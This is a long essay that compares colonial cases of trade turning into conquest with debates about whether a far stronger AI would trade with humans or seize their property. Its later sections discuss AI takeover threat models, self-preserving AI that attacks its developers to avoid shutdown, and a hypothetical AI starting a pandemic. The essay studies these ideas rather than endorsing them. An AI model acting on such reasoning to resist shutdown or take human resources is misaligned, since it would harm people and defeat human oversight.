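The model, which writers on AI have since taken up, assumes a single caravan that always wins a fight and always goes home afterwards. The caravan's departure matters as much as the credit. The East India Company's agents in Dacca, who stayed in the city, had used advances to trap weavers in debt. States eventually established a lasting presence in central Africa too. Leeson (2004), an earlier draft of *Trading with Bandits*, dates official Portuguese control of Moxico, in eastern Angola, to as early as 1895, but suggests that control of the wider region was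 not effective until perhaps 1910. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, which belonged to King Leopold II of Belgium, agents held women hostage until their men brought in rubber. People could not protect themselves by leaving the rubber in the forest, because their employer had a permanent garrison to force them to collect it.

### From slaves to palm oil

Europeans had bought slaves from African rulers and merchants on the West African coast since the fifteenth century. The sellers had armies, and disease made inland expeditions dangerous. Nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836 died each year.

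Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then pressed other countries to end theirs. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018) compiled trade figures for more than 50 African products in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble* to trace what followed. At the height of the slave trade, commodities made up less than a tenth of West Africa's exports by value. Commodity exports overtook slave exports in the 1830s, and by the 1880s they were worth more than slave exports had ever been. Palm oil was used to make soap and to grease machinery. Further north, Senegal and the Gambia exported gum, which European factories used as an adhesive, and groundnuts for their oil.

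Slave raiding had favoured rulers with soldiers, whereas a family could make palm oil. The shift from selling slaves to selling palm oil weakened the old rulers in some places, but in the Niger delta established rulers and trading houses kept control of the market. People inland made the oil, African traders brought it down the rivers by canoe, and European firms paid those traders commissions. Most of the firms stayed at the coast until the 1880s.

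### Jaja of Opobo

Jaja was born around 1821 and began his career as a slave in the household of the king of Bonny, a delta port. He became a rich trader and then fought a war against the king. *Ja Ja of Opobo* recounts that during the peace talks he moved with his followers to the mouth of the Imo River, the main route to the palm-oil country. In 1870 he proclaimed his settlement there, Opobo, an independent state.

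Britain recognised Jaja as king in a treaty of 1873. According to *Removing Rulers in the Niger Delta, 1887–1897*, the British did not want to pay to protect merchants in Opobo, so the treaty barred European trading posts there and closed the river to traders above a certain point. Jaja defended his monopoly with violence. The Guardian (Nigeria) reports that in 1881 he raided about seven villages on the Qua Ibo River and executed about 100 people for trading directly with Europeans.

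In 1884 the British consul, Edward Hewett, toured the region with printed treaties of protection, hoping to get signatures before the French did. He assured Jaja that "the Queen does not want to take your country or your markets". Jaja signed only after striking out the article that allowed free trade throughout his territory.

The British firms had formed a cartel to stop paying commissions to African traders. Jaja broke it by offering one member, Miller, Brother and Company of Glasgow, a large share of his trade. The other firms tried to go upriver and buy the oil themselves. He turned back their white agents and had their African ones flogged, and the firms asked for a warship. In 1886 the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, ignored the missing article and told Jaja that the 1873 treaty no longer applied and that no chief could obstruct trade for his own benefit.

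Harry Johnston, the acting consul in 1887, wanted to remove Jaja. Jaja sent his sons and several chiefs to London to argue his case, with some success. Lord Salisbury, the new foreign secretary, found no cause for war "according to any sort of rules of international right" and ordered an investigation. Johnston then telegraphed for permission to remove Jaja. Ten minutes before his request arrived, the Foreign Office had sent him a telegram approving his earlier conduct, and he took it as permission.

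On 19 September Johnston invited Jaja to a meeting and promised not to use force. When Jaja came, Johnston told him that he must go to Accra for an inquiry and that the British would crush any resistance. Jaja left within the hour. The admiral who held the inquiry found it unproven that Jaja had barred trade to the main market in dispute, but recommended exile anyway, because Jaja's presence "would be fatal to peace and progress". Jaja died in 1891 on his way home. Salisbury had already admitted privately that the deportation could not be justified by European notions of good faith.

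When Britain removed Jaja, it still wanted the palm oil that Opobo sold. The firms wanted more of it and a larger share of the profit. Jaja's leverage came from controlling a river, so the firms could do without him as long as they had the people who made the oil. A middleman like this is easier to replace than a skilled producer, because buyers who get past him can still obtain the goods.

Johnston, a local agent, had acted ahead of his orders, but when London discovered this it ratified Jaja's removal instead of sending him home, partly to protect itself from a lawsuit. Jaja had negotiated the text of his treaty carefully, but Britain, as the stronger side, decided what it meant, and it had come to mean less than he thought. In 1884 British officials still generally treated protection as a relationship whose limits were set by treaty. By 1895 the government's lawyers held that a protectorate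 over an "uncivilised" country gave the protecting power whatever jurisdiction it needed.

### Cheaper force and higher prices

Medicine and machinery made it much easier to send Europeans inland. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger lost about a third of its European members, mostly to fever. In 1854 the crew of a steamer took quinine, a drug made from tree bark, during months on the same river system, and none of the Europeans died. Later, gunboats could threaten towns far from the sea, and by the 1890s a few men with a Maxim machine gun could stop a charge by hundreds.

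The timing of these technologies does not match the partition very neatly, however. Quinine and river steamers were available thirty years before it. Hiram Maxim demonstrated his gun only in 1884, the year the partition began, so the gun helped Europeans conquer the interior but does less to explain why they first claimed it. Frankema and colleagues sensibly point out that lower costs made conquest feasible without making it desirable.

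The economic historian A. G. Hopkins argued that the partition of Africa came in a slump. Palm oil prices fell after the 1860s, and in his account African states fought over the shrinking revenue and raised tolls to make up for it. European merchants then asked their governments to intervene. J. F. Ade Ajayi and Ralph Austen objected that overseas trade was too small a part of the Yoruba economy, in what is now south-western Nigeria, to explain the wars there.

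Frankema and colleagues accept that the price of palm oil fell but find that the prices of West Africa's exports as a whole did not. The region's terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, roughly doubled between 1835 and 1885, because gum and groundnut prices kept rising after palm oil prices had begun to fall. Export volumes rose as well. Between 1853 and 1885, the quantity of imported goods that West Africa's exports could buy grew by nearly 5 per cent a year, more than quadrupling over the period. Higher relative prices accounted for 55 per cent of this growth in the French areas and 32 per cent in the British ones.

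The boom mattered far more to France than to Britain. In the 1880s West Africa supplied about 15 per cent of French colonial exports and about 1 per cent of British ones, even excluding Canada and Australia. France also moved first; between 1876 and 1879 its government prepared the decision to push inland from Senegal. It had already been spending more on forts in the groundnut and gum districts and less further south, where its trade was shrinking.

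So French conquest followed rising gains from trade, whereas the British attacked Jaja when palm oil was cheap and merchants were complaining about their profits. Both are easy to explain after the fact, which is a reason for caution. Suppose again that trade brings 10 a year and seizure 15, so that a war costing less than 50 is worth fighting. If every price doubles, trade brings 20 and seizure 30, and the break-even cost of war rises to 100. A boom can therefore make conquest pay even though trade has also become more profitable. A slump lowers both figures, but it also makes a middleman's commission harder to bear. The incentive to conquer depends on the difference between the gains from seizure and those from trade, which cannot be worked out from export prices alone.

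Frankema and colleagues concede that nobody can formally test whether France would have invaded without the boom. Prices had also been rising for over forty years before the invasion. French planners overestimated what they would gain, especially the gold of the inland states. Their campaigns disrupted trade so badly that West Africa's share of French colonial exports fell to under 8 per cent in the 1890s. The conquest also came near the peak of the boom, and the terms of trade declined from the mid-1880s until 1939.

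### The cost of waiting

European rivalry explains the speed of the partition better than prices or guns do. The rulers of the Cameroons asked for an English government in 1879, and Britain took four years to agree. When Hewett set out in 1884 to bring them under British protection, the German consul-general got there before him, which showed other officials that delay could lose territory to a rival.

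At the Berlin Conference of 1884–1885, the European powers agreed that a state taking a new protectorate on the African coast should notify the others. Making a claim could require little more than sending a consul with printed forms. Britain announced a protectorate over the Niger districts in June 1885, mainly to keep other powers out, but did not set up an effective administration on the coast until 1891. To save money, it let a chartered company, the Royal Niger Company, govern much of the lower Niger until 1899.

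Rivalry between empires had protected Native nations around the Great Lakes because each empire needed them as allies. In the Niger delta, Britain wanted treaties with local rulers more than their military help, and rulers who signed promised not to deal with any other foreign power. Jaja could still play one Glasgow firm off against its competitors, but he could no longer seek an alliance with France.

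### Informal control

British ministers were reluctant to pay for African colonies, but Britain still exercised informal control, meaning power over another country's trade and policy without governing it. Consuls backed by warships settled trade disputes in the Niger Delta, and in the early 1850s Britain helped to unseat the rulers of Lagos and Bonny.

Gallagher and Robinson (1953) argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* that historians had misread the nineteenth century by counting only colonies. Britain took New Zealand, Natal, Hong Kong, the Punjab and several other territories between 1841 and 1851, although the usual account held that it lost interest in empire while it believed in free trade and regained that interest after 1880. It also extended its influence in places it never annexed. By 1880, about five sixths of its accumulated lending abroad was outside its formal empire.

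They argued that Britain's aim stayed the same while its method varied. It wanted secure trade and safe routes, "by informal means if possible, or by formal annexations when necessary". Influence was enough if local rulers kept order and cooperated, but Britain was more likely to annex if they could not or would not, or if a rival threatened to move in. In a later book, the two historians argued that Britain joined the partition of Africa chiefly to protect its route to Asia. That may hold for Britain, but France had prepared its advance from Senegal before the British occupied Egypt and its canal in 1882.

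D. C. M. Platt made the best-known attack on the thesis in *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* (1968). He denied that mid-Victorian governments saw their responsibilities so broadly, and argued that Gallagher and Robinson had credited them with a later generation's ambition to promote British supremacy. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces a second dispute, over whether influence without rule counts as empire. Martin Lynn, who studied West Africa before the partition, thought the difficulty there was less about evidence than about what the word "empire" could reasonably cover.

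The thesis is also hard to use for prediction, because it treats peaceful trade as evidence that informal control worked and annexation as evidence that it failed. The idea of failure can be very loose, as it was in Opobo. Jaja kept order there and the oil trade continued. His rule failed only in the sense that some merchants and a consul wanted better terms than he would give.

### Siam between two empires

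Siam is a useful test because informal control lasted there. In 1855 Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, arrived in Bangkok to negotiate a trade treaty. King Mongkut knew that Britain had recently defeated China and Burma, and agreed within a month. The treaty capped import duties at 3 per cent, ended most royal trading monopolies and put British subjects under their own consul instead of Siamese courts. Other Western states soon obtained similar terms. Siam's rice exports grew more than tenfold over the next half-century, and British firms handled much of the trade.

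This is what Gallagher and Robinson would expect. Mongkut gave Britain by treaty most of what it could have wanted from a conquest, and his son Chulalongkorn built a central administration that could keep order and collect taxes. Chulalongkorn also hired foreign advisers from several countries, which made it harder for any one of them to dominate his government. Mongkut accepted the clause that Jaja refused. This left Siam with much less control over its revenue but removed a British motive for conquest.

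It did not satisfy France, which wanted land next to its colonies in Indochina. In 1867 Siam recognised a French protectorate over most of Cambodia. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up the Lao territories east of the Mekong. Britain advised Siam to accept the French terms. Siam ceded more territory to France in 1904 and 1907. In 1909 it transferred its claims over four Malay states to Britain. In return, Britain lent Siam money for a railway and agreed to give up the separate British courts there in stages.

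Neither empire wanted a long common border with the other. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into the central river basin, where most of Siam's trade and population were, without the other's consent. The agreement left the outlying regions exposed, and Siam had no part in making it.

Neighbouring Burma faced the same two empires. Britain already held the south, and in 1885 the king in the north tried to balance it by making a commercial treaty with France. Within a year Britain had invaded and annexed the rest of the country, motivated partly by fear of France and partly by the Burmese government's fine on a British timber company. The comparison suggests that rivalry protects a weaker state when seizing it would risk a serious confrontation between the rivals. Either empire would have run that risk in central Siam, whereas in Burma Britain could move first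 and France could do little about it. Siam also had outlying territories to give away, many of them home to Lao, Khmer and Malay peoples who had not chosen Siamese rule either.

### Counting only the conquests

Someone who looks only at colonies will find that trade with a stronger power nearly always ended in conquest, because places that were never conquered are left out. Gallagher and Robinson compared studying formal empire alone to judging icebergs only by the parts above the water.

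A list of conquests that began as trade does not show how often unequal trade led to conquest. If a historian lists 20 such conquests, they could be 80 per cent of 25 unequal trading relationships or 10 per cent of 200. The list can also mislead about causes. If a rival empire was nearby in 15 of the 20 conquests, rivalry may seem to make conquest more likely. But if a rival was also nearby in 135 of 180 relationships that did not end in conquest, the proportion is 75 per cent in both groups, and a rival's presence does not help predict conquest.

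Siam helps balance the cases that ended in annexation, as does Ethiopia, which bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Much of Latin America also traded with Britain for a century without becoming British territory. But there is no agreed list of all the cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw one up. Hewett had already sent 37 treaties to London by the time he persuaded Jaja to sign. Counting each signatory as a separate case would make conquest look overwhelmingly common. The partition of Africa is closer to one event than to hundreds of independent ones, because the same few governments made the decisions in the same few years.

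Whether trade lasted or gave way to conquest also depends on the date chosen. In 1870, most of West Africa would have counted as a place where trade had lasted, but by 1900 nearly all of it would have counted as conquered. Siam would have counted as independent in both years, although it had lost Laos by 1900.

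## How these histories entered the argument about AI

Early arguments about whether a superior AI would trade with people relied on economic theory and used very little history. By 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk began, were discussing whether comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with humans instead of attacking them.

In an example from the forum, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos, and it would gain a thousand times as much energy as it saves by trading. If it would lose only the trade by failing, it would gain on average from trying whenever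 its chance of success was better than one in a thousand.

Some forum members pointed out that rich countries seldom invade poor ones for profit, since much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which take effort to rebuild. Others brought up the colonial era, and members then argued about whether Britain had ever made money from its American colonies.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey that one of its authors quoted in the discussion, raised a different problem. An AI might eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. The survey compared human workers to British horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924. Employers would have kept the horses at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

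The Dutch East India Company replaced its suppliers in the Banda Islands. In Bengal, the English East India Company had no substitute for skilled weavers, so it kept them working. An AI that could build its own workers would have less reason to keep people working.

### Small forces against large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used history to ask whether an AI that started with few resources could take over. He offered three counterexamples to the view, held by some researchers, that an AI would first need more power than the rest of the world combined.

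Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in a capital of more than 200,000 people, fled the city with heavy losses in 1520, and came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

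Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the place, quarrels internally and has only somewhat better technology and strategy. An AI might therefore take over without any miraculous weapon. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing allies for the next battle.

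Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and a civil war followed. Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion, saying it held at least in times of chaos, but withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories.

The order of events in Mexico doesn't settle the dispute. Cortés had captured the emperor and found his main allies before smallpox broke out, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But the Aztecs drove him out of their capital before the epidemic reached it, and he took the city only after the epidemic.

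Critics also thought the gap in technology was larger than Kokotajlo allowed. Steel and cavalry were ancient in Europe but new in the Americas, so a Roman army would have had many of the same advantages. At the final siege, only about one in a hundred soldiers on Cortés's side was Spanish. The people of Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, used him as much as he used them, and they kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. Clive's victory at Plassey also depended on a conspiracy within the nawab's army. The cases are good evidence that a small force can win if local rivals want its help, but weaker evidence that a slight technical lead is enough.

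Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best example in one respect, because his enemies had cannon and disease did not help him. But he took ports rather than empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea.

Kokotajlo had also looked for a third success after thinking of two. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned parties that starved in the Americas and supposed that some attempts on India had failed too. Josiah Child's war against the Mughals was one such failure.

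All three commanders set out to seize territory soon after they arrived. Their campaigns are relevant to what an AI might lose by using force, but they do little to explain why a power stops trading after a century.

### Ants and paperclips

People who doubted that an AI would trade with humans often said that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that humans would if they could. She estimated that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes and mend cracks. In her view, the trade never happens because nobody can tell ants what to do or what they would get for it, whereas an AI could tell humans both. She granted that humans might eventually become less useful to AI than talking ants would be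 to humans.

Grace is right that trade needs communication, but communication did little to protect the weaker side in these histories. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and Jaja of Opobo edited his own treaty. Grace also counts "go over there and we won't kill you" as a message that would make for a productive trade with ants, but it is dispossession when one people says it to another.

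Barnett argued that even an AI with unwelcome goals would usually do better by getting rich lawfully than by going to war. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* he imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. Theft or violence might get it shut down, leaving it unable to make any. If the law let it own property and trade, it could buy paperclips instead. A more capable AI could earn higher wages. Barnett has also argued that planning a coup is dangerous because each added ally might expose it. He also argues that AIs will "get old" as better ones replace them, so they would not want to set a precedent that allows the strong to rob the obsolete.

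He supported this with Fearon's point that rational parties can usually find a bargain they both prefer to war. A reader objected that such a bargain may be impossible if the AI's best option is a secret crime. For example, an AI might profit from starting a pandemic, even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught, but it could not negotiate over this without revealing its plan. If it made the threat openly and people gave in, it could return almost immediately with a larger demand.

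A stronger party can keep to the law and still leave the weaker one with very little. Māori lost more land through sales than through confiscation, and Jefferson planned to use debt to get Native nations to sell land. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* warned that a clever AI could respect people's property rights while talking them into one ruinous trade after another.

### Land, labour and the fur trade

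Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, brought Native Americans into the argument about comparative advantage in September 2024. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky wrote that Europeans would not necessarily do best by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". Yudkowsky added that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist.

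*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts these conclusions but clarifies the reasoning. Europe could have grown richer through peaceful trade, as the theorem implies, but perhaps richer still by taking the land.

Yudkowsky's comparison of land and labour fits the American frontier, where settlers wanted farms. It fits northern Canada much less well, because the fur traders there had no better use for the land even in the early twentieth century.

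In 2025 Simon Lermen made a similar argument on LessWrong, criticising an online tool that Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, had made to illustrate comparative advantage between humans and AIs. Lermen wrote that a far stronger party often does better by taking than by trading, giving the example that "we didn't trade much with Native Americans". A reader called this wildly mistaken and listed the fur and deerskin trades, many land purchases, and wampum, the shell beads that were once legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen answered that the trade was still very minor compared with the theft. *on comparative advantage and agi* objected that Lermen had read too much into Krier's tool and attacked a position nobody held.

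The reader was right about the trade. But this correction should not reassure anyone about AI, because two centuries of valuable trade did not stop Canada from taking the prairies.

### Property rights that leave humans out

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and his co-authors also appealed to history in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that deals between human groups hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. An AI that wanted to preserve itself might make a deal while it was too weak to take over, but would probably keep it only until it was strong enough. Large imbalances between human groups, they write, have "generally turned out badly for the underdog", though they give no examples. They suggest that invasive species may be a better comparison than predators and prey, since developers are designing AIs to do what humans now do.

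The cases in this history support those claims, although Siam, which lost its outer provinces, fared far better than the Bandanese. Deals could also outlast the balance of power, as they did in Rupert's Land after the Hudson's Bay Company gained its monopoly.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, published online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether AIs would need property rights among themselves and so end up respecting everyone's. They argue that two AIs could agree to leave each other's possessions alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Likewise, nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen concludes that he would rob his neighbours. They add that until fairly recently, people did not even respect the property of humans from other cultures.

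Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better ways of judging each other than by how they treat humans. An AI might inspect another's mind to check that it was honest, or the two might jointly build a third AI that both could trust. They compare human ownership in such a world to a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. Nobody could predict when the city's human residents would take over, but they very likely would.

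### Assadi's case for sharing the law

*The case for AI property rights*, which Guive Assadi last revised in January 2026, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AIs would have trouble leaving humans out of that system. Salib and Goldstein had made a similar proposal, but theirs assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi thinks his would protect people who have stopped working and live off what they own.

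He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. In his view they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People would stop investing and working, leaving less for the states to buy with the wealth they had taken. He thinks AIs that robbed humans would alarm other AIs in the same way.

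Assadi's main evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. He discussed it with host Daniel Filan in the February 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest fell by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

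Assadi describes three ways AIs could keep property rights and still exclude humans. First, a single AI could overtake everyone else within days and so need no one's trust. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of an explosion in AI capability driven by better software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. Second, AIs that were superhumanly good at coordinating might protect only each other, but he expects them to still have private information and trouble keeping promises, as Fearon's states do. Third, humans might be unable to follow the AIs' contracts or software. He replies that a man selling ice cream on the beach could never follow Amazon's, yet Amazon does not rob him.

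AIs might also exclude humans just for being human. Assadi thinks they would be more likely to think this way if people denied them rights, and points out that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

He also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The British left many Indian princes on their thrones. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, which made Mexico easier to run. The story goes that after the Mongols invaded north China, an adviser named Yelü Chucai talked them out of killing the inhabitants and turning the fields into pasture by arguing that taxing the inhabitants would bring in more money.

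Assadi regards Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee as an irrational departure from Jefferson's policy, one that taught nations further west not to trust the United States. Tasmania is the most plausible case he knows of in which total expropriation clearly benefited the conquerors. He argues that the gap in technology there was enormous, that there was no authority to negotiate with, and that the two sides had never shared a property system. He considers it the closest historical match to the kind of conquest that arguments about AI risk depend on. He would put the chance of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they had none.

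### Filan's replies

Filan doubted the comparison with Alaska because Alaskans produce things and are much like other Americans. Filan argued that if AIs did all the useful work, they could exclude everyone who produced nothing, and an AI with a job would have no reason to fear the same treatment. Assadi answered that most AIs would expect newer ones to make them useless one day, so they would not want liquidating the useless to be normal.

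Filan then supposed that the best AIs never became obsolete and made up 60 per cent of the workforce, while weaker AIs made up the rest. Assadi thought that robbing humans might cause the weaker AIs to strike, or to destroy their own computers if they expected to be robbed next. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could run more copies of themselves on any hardware they seized. The two noted that Americans, by contrast, would not gain copies of themselves by conquering Alaska.

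Even without total expropriation, an AI that followed Jefferson's example could take nine tenths of what humans own. In Assadi's telling, Jefferson thought that Native nations who took up modern farming would need perhaps a tenth of their land, so the United States could have the rest. When Filan asked about this, Assadi called it a semi-coerced sale and said it was economically rational, though not necessarily just.

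Filan also worried that one breach would lead to others. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39 per cent. With 500 AIs, it would be 92 per cent. After the first seizure, the rest would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning". He hoped that AIs would police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

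### Checking Assadi's history

War Communism attacked almost everyone's property at once, during a civil war. Colonial governments usually took property from one group while protecting it for another, and the protected group's economy did not collapse. Americans rushed to buy federal land within a few years of Georgia's lottery of Cherokee land, so they evidently did not expect the government to take their property next. The record supports Yudkowsky and Soares on this point.

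Assadi could reply that Georgians did not expect to end up in the Cherokee's position, whereas an AI may well expect to become obsolete. No colonial case tests this directly, but the closest are the weaker peoples who helped a stronger power against their neighbours. Some Māori tribes fought for the government and lost land anyway, and the Cherokee had fought on Jackson's side in 1814. Both had reason to fear that they would be next, but they still helped.

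Assadi is right that conquerors seldom took everything, but they could still take a great deal. The ruler of Awadh kept his throne but paid the East India Company most of his revenue. Princes and Aztec nobles survived because they were useful for governing everyone else, so their survival is weak evidence of how their subjects fared. Yelü Chucai's advice, if the story is true, worked because Chinese farmers were worth more to the Mongols than pasture, and it would not have persuaded a conqueror with a better use for the land.

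Assadi's account omits the Banda Islands, which are a serious problem for it. The Bandanese were experienced merchants whose leaders negotiated contracts, and the technology gap was much smaller than the one he describes in Tasmania. The Dutch company still profited from getting rid of nearly all of them, so total expropriation can pay even when the victims are able to trade and negotiate.

Cherokee removal was also less of a break with Jefferson than Assadi suggests. Jefferson's administration had promised to clear Native title in Georgia, and he had already raised the possibility of driving tribes across the Mississippi in his letter to Harrison. Other nations kept signing treaties for more than thirty years after the Removal Act. The later wars with the Santee and the Lakota had more to do with broken promises to those nations than with Cherokee removal.

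Assadi's argument is stronger on the cost to ordinary taxpayers. But calling removal irrational treats the United States as a single decision-maker, even though the Georgians who got the land gained a great deal from it. A group of AIs could likewise gain from a seizure that harmed most other AIs.

Assadi is least reliable on Tasmania. He compares its people to a human group from half a million years ago, although they were modern humans whose isolation began about 12,000 years ago. They made deals with sealers, so what happened cannot be explained by settlers having no one to negotiate with. The settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people on it. This makes Tasmania a more worrying precedent than he thinks, because humans could end up in the same position with AI however well they negotiate.

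### How AI differs from a colonial power

Assadi expects a better outcome with AI mainly because it will start out inside human society. AIs learn from human writing, use human languages and may work for years in human organisations under human law. Most colonial powers arrived with their own laws and imposed them later.

The East India Company is a partial exception. It acquired its first land in Bengal, and later the right to collect the province's taxes, under Mughal law, but sharing a legal system did not restrain it once it had the stronger army. The Cherokee lost their land even though they had won in the Supreme Court. Law protects the ice cream seller because someone stronger than Amazon will enforce it. Humans would similarly need an enforcer that AIs could not overpower or replace.

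AI also depends on humans in a way that no colonial power depended on the people it conquered. The Dutch could sail home from Banda, but an AI runs on chips and electricity that people make and maintain. Until robots can do that work, an AI that exterminated humans would also destroy itself. This dependence might not prevent a takeover, though. Bengio and his co-authors point out that an AI without robots could still pay people, persuade them or influence their leaders. The East India Company conquered Bengal with mostly Indian soldiers and later borrowed from Indian lenders. It needed many Indians, but this gave them little power over it because they did not act together.

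Copying could end the dependence sooner, because an AI with enough hardware could copy a skilled worker almost at once. Bengal's weavers were protected because nobody else could do their work, and copying would remove that protection.

The speed of change matters too, but its effect is harder to predict. In the colonial cases, power usually shifted over decades. Assadi's plan depends on AI improving slowly enough to become part of the economy before it can do without humans. On Powell's account, large, rapid shifts in power are the most likely to cause war. But gradual change was not safe for the weaker side either. The Cree had two centuries to adapt to the fur trade, and still lost most of their land within a generation of Canada's arrival.

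The difference that could help humans most is that they build the AI. The Bandanese had no say in what the Dutch directors wanted, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and can test it before giving it power. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to leave them their property even if seizing it were easy and profitable. Bengio and his co-authors doubt that current training methods can reliably produce such an AI, and fear that they may instead produce one intent on preserving itself. Assadi expects the first capable AIs to be fairly easy to align with human wishes, but he wants property rights in place partly because he thinks the values of later generations of AI will drift.

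## Models of when a far stronger AI would trade, tax or seize

History suggests that a stronger party's dependence on a weaker one can protect the weaker party, and that the stronger party's patience sometimes can too, but it does not show how much of either would be enough. A few economists, lawyers and philosophers have used simple models to try to work this out for AI. Their answers differ mostly because they assume different things about how much an AI would still need people.

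### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI has some goals that the company doesn't share, the company loses money whenever the AI pursues them, so it wants to retrain the AI or shut it down. The AI can't achieve anything once shut down, so it has a reason to disable the company and anyone likely to take the company's side.

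In their game, each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is any attempt to stop the other permanently, so it includes shutting an AI down. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000.

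Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. People would then exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and would have to leave it part of the 5,000 they could get from a passive AI. The AI submits only if it gets more than 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A split of 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AI meets both conditions, but no split would if the total were only 3,999. People also lose something by granting the right, so the AI would have to worry that they might later withdraw it.

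Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since there might be no court left after a breach. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, just more than a successful attack, so a side that expects to trade that often does better by keeping the peace.

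This sum treats the last trade as worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that valuing later trades less would generally just require more trades, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice. For trading to be better, the figure would have to be above 0.9994. An AI that made thousands of trades a day might well meet that standard, but this means trades have to be frequent as well as profitable.

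Even with contract rights, peace is not certain, because an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking too. The rights add a peaceful outcome that both sides would prefer, and Salib and Goldstein hope that passing a law to grant them would show AIs that people intend to choose peace.

### Why they set aside the most capable AIs

The argument applies only to AIs with what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, which might win a war against people but would risk a great deal by starting one. People can switch off a weaker AI. A much stronger AI could win with almost no losses and might need nothing that people have. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, people would die whether or not they had granted the AI rights.

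They think an AI could be better than people at every task without reaching that point. In their example, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, any chip time it uses to steer repair robots is time it can't use to find primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI gains by paying them to look after its servers. If it is short of energy, people are using up what it needs most, and it would do better to let them starve.

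People's survival could therefore depend on which of the AI's supplies runs short. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might end an energy shortage, for instance by helping build fusion reactors. That is possible, but an AI able to do that might also be able to build robots to look after servers.

They admit that property rights could make a moderately powerful AI rich enough to stop needing peace. To prevent this, they would ban AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. They also want people to remain able to hurt an AI that attacked, for example with an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips.

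### Goldstein on war with AI

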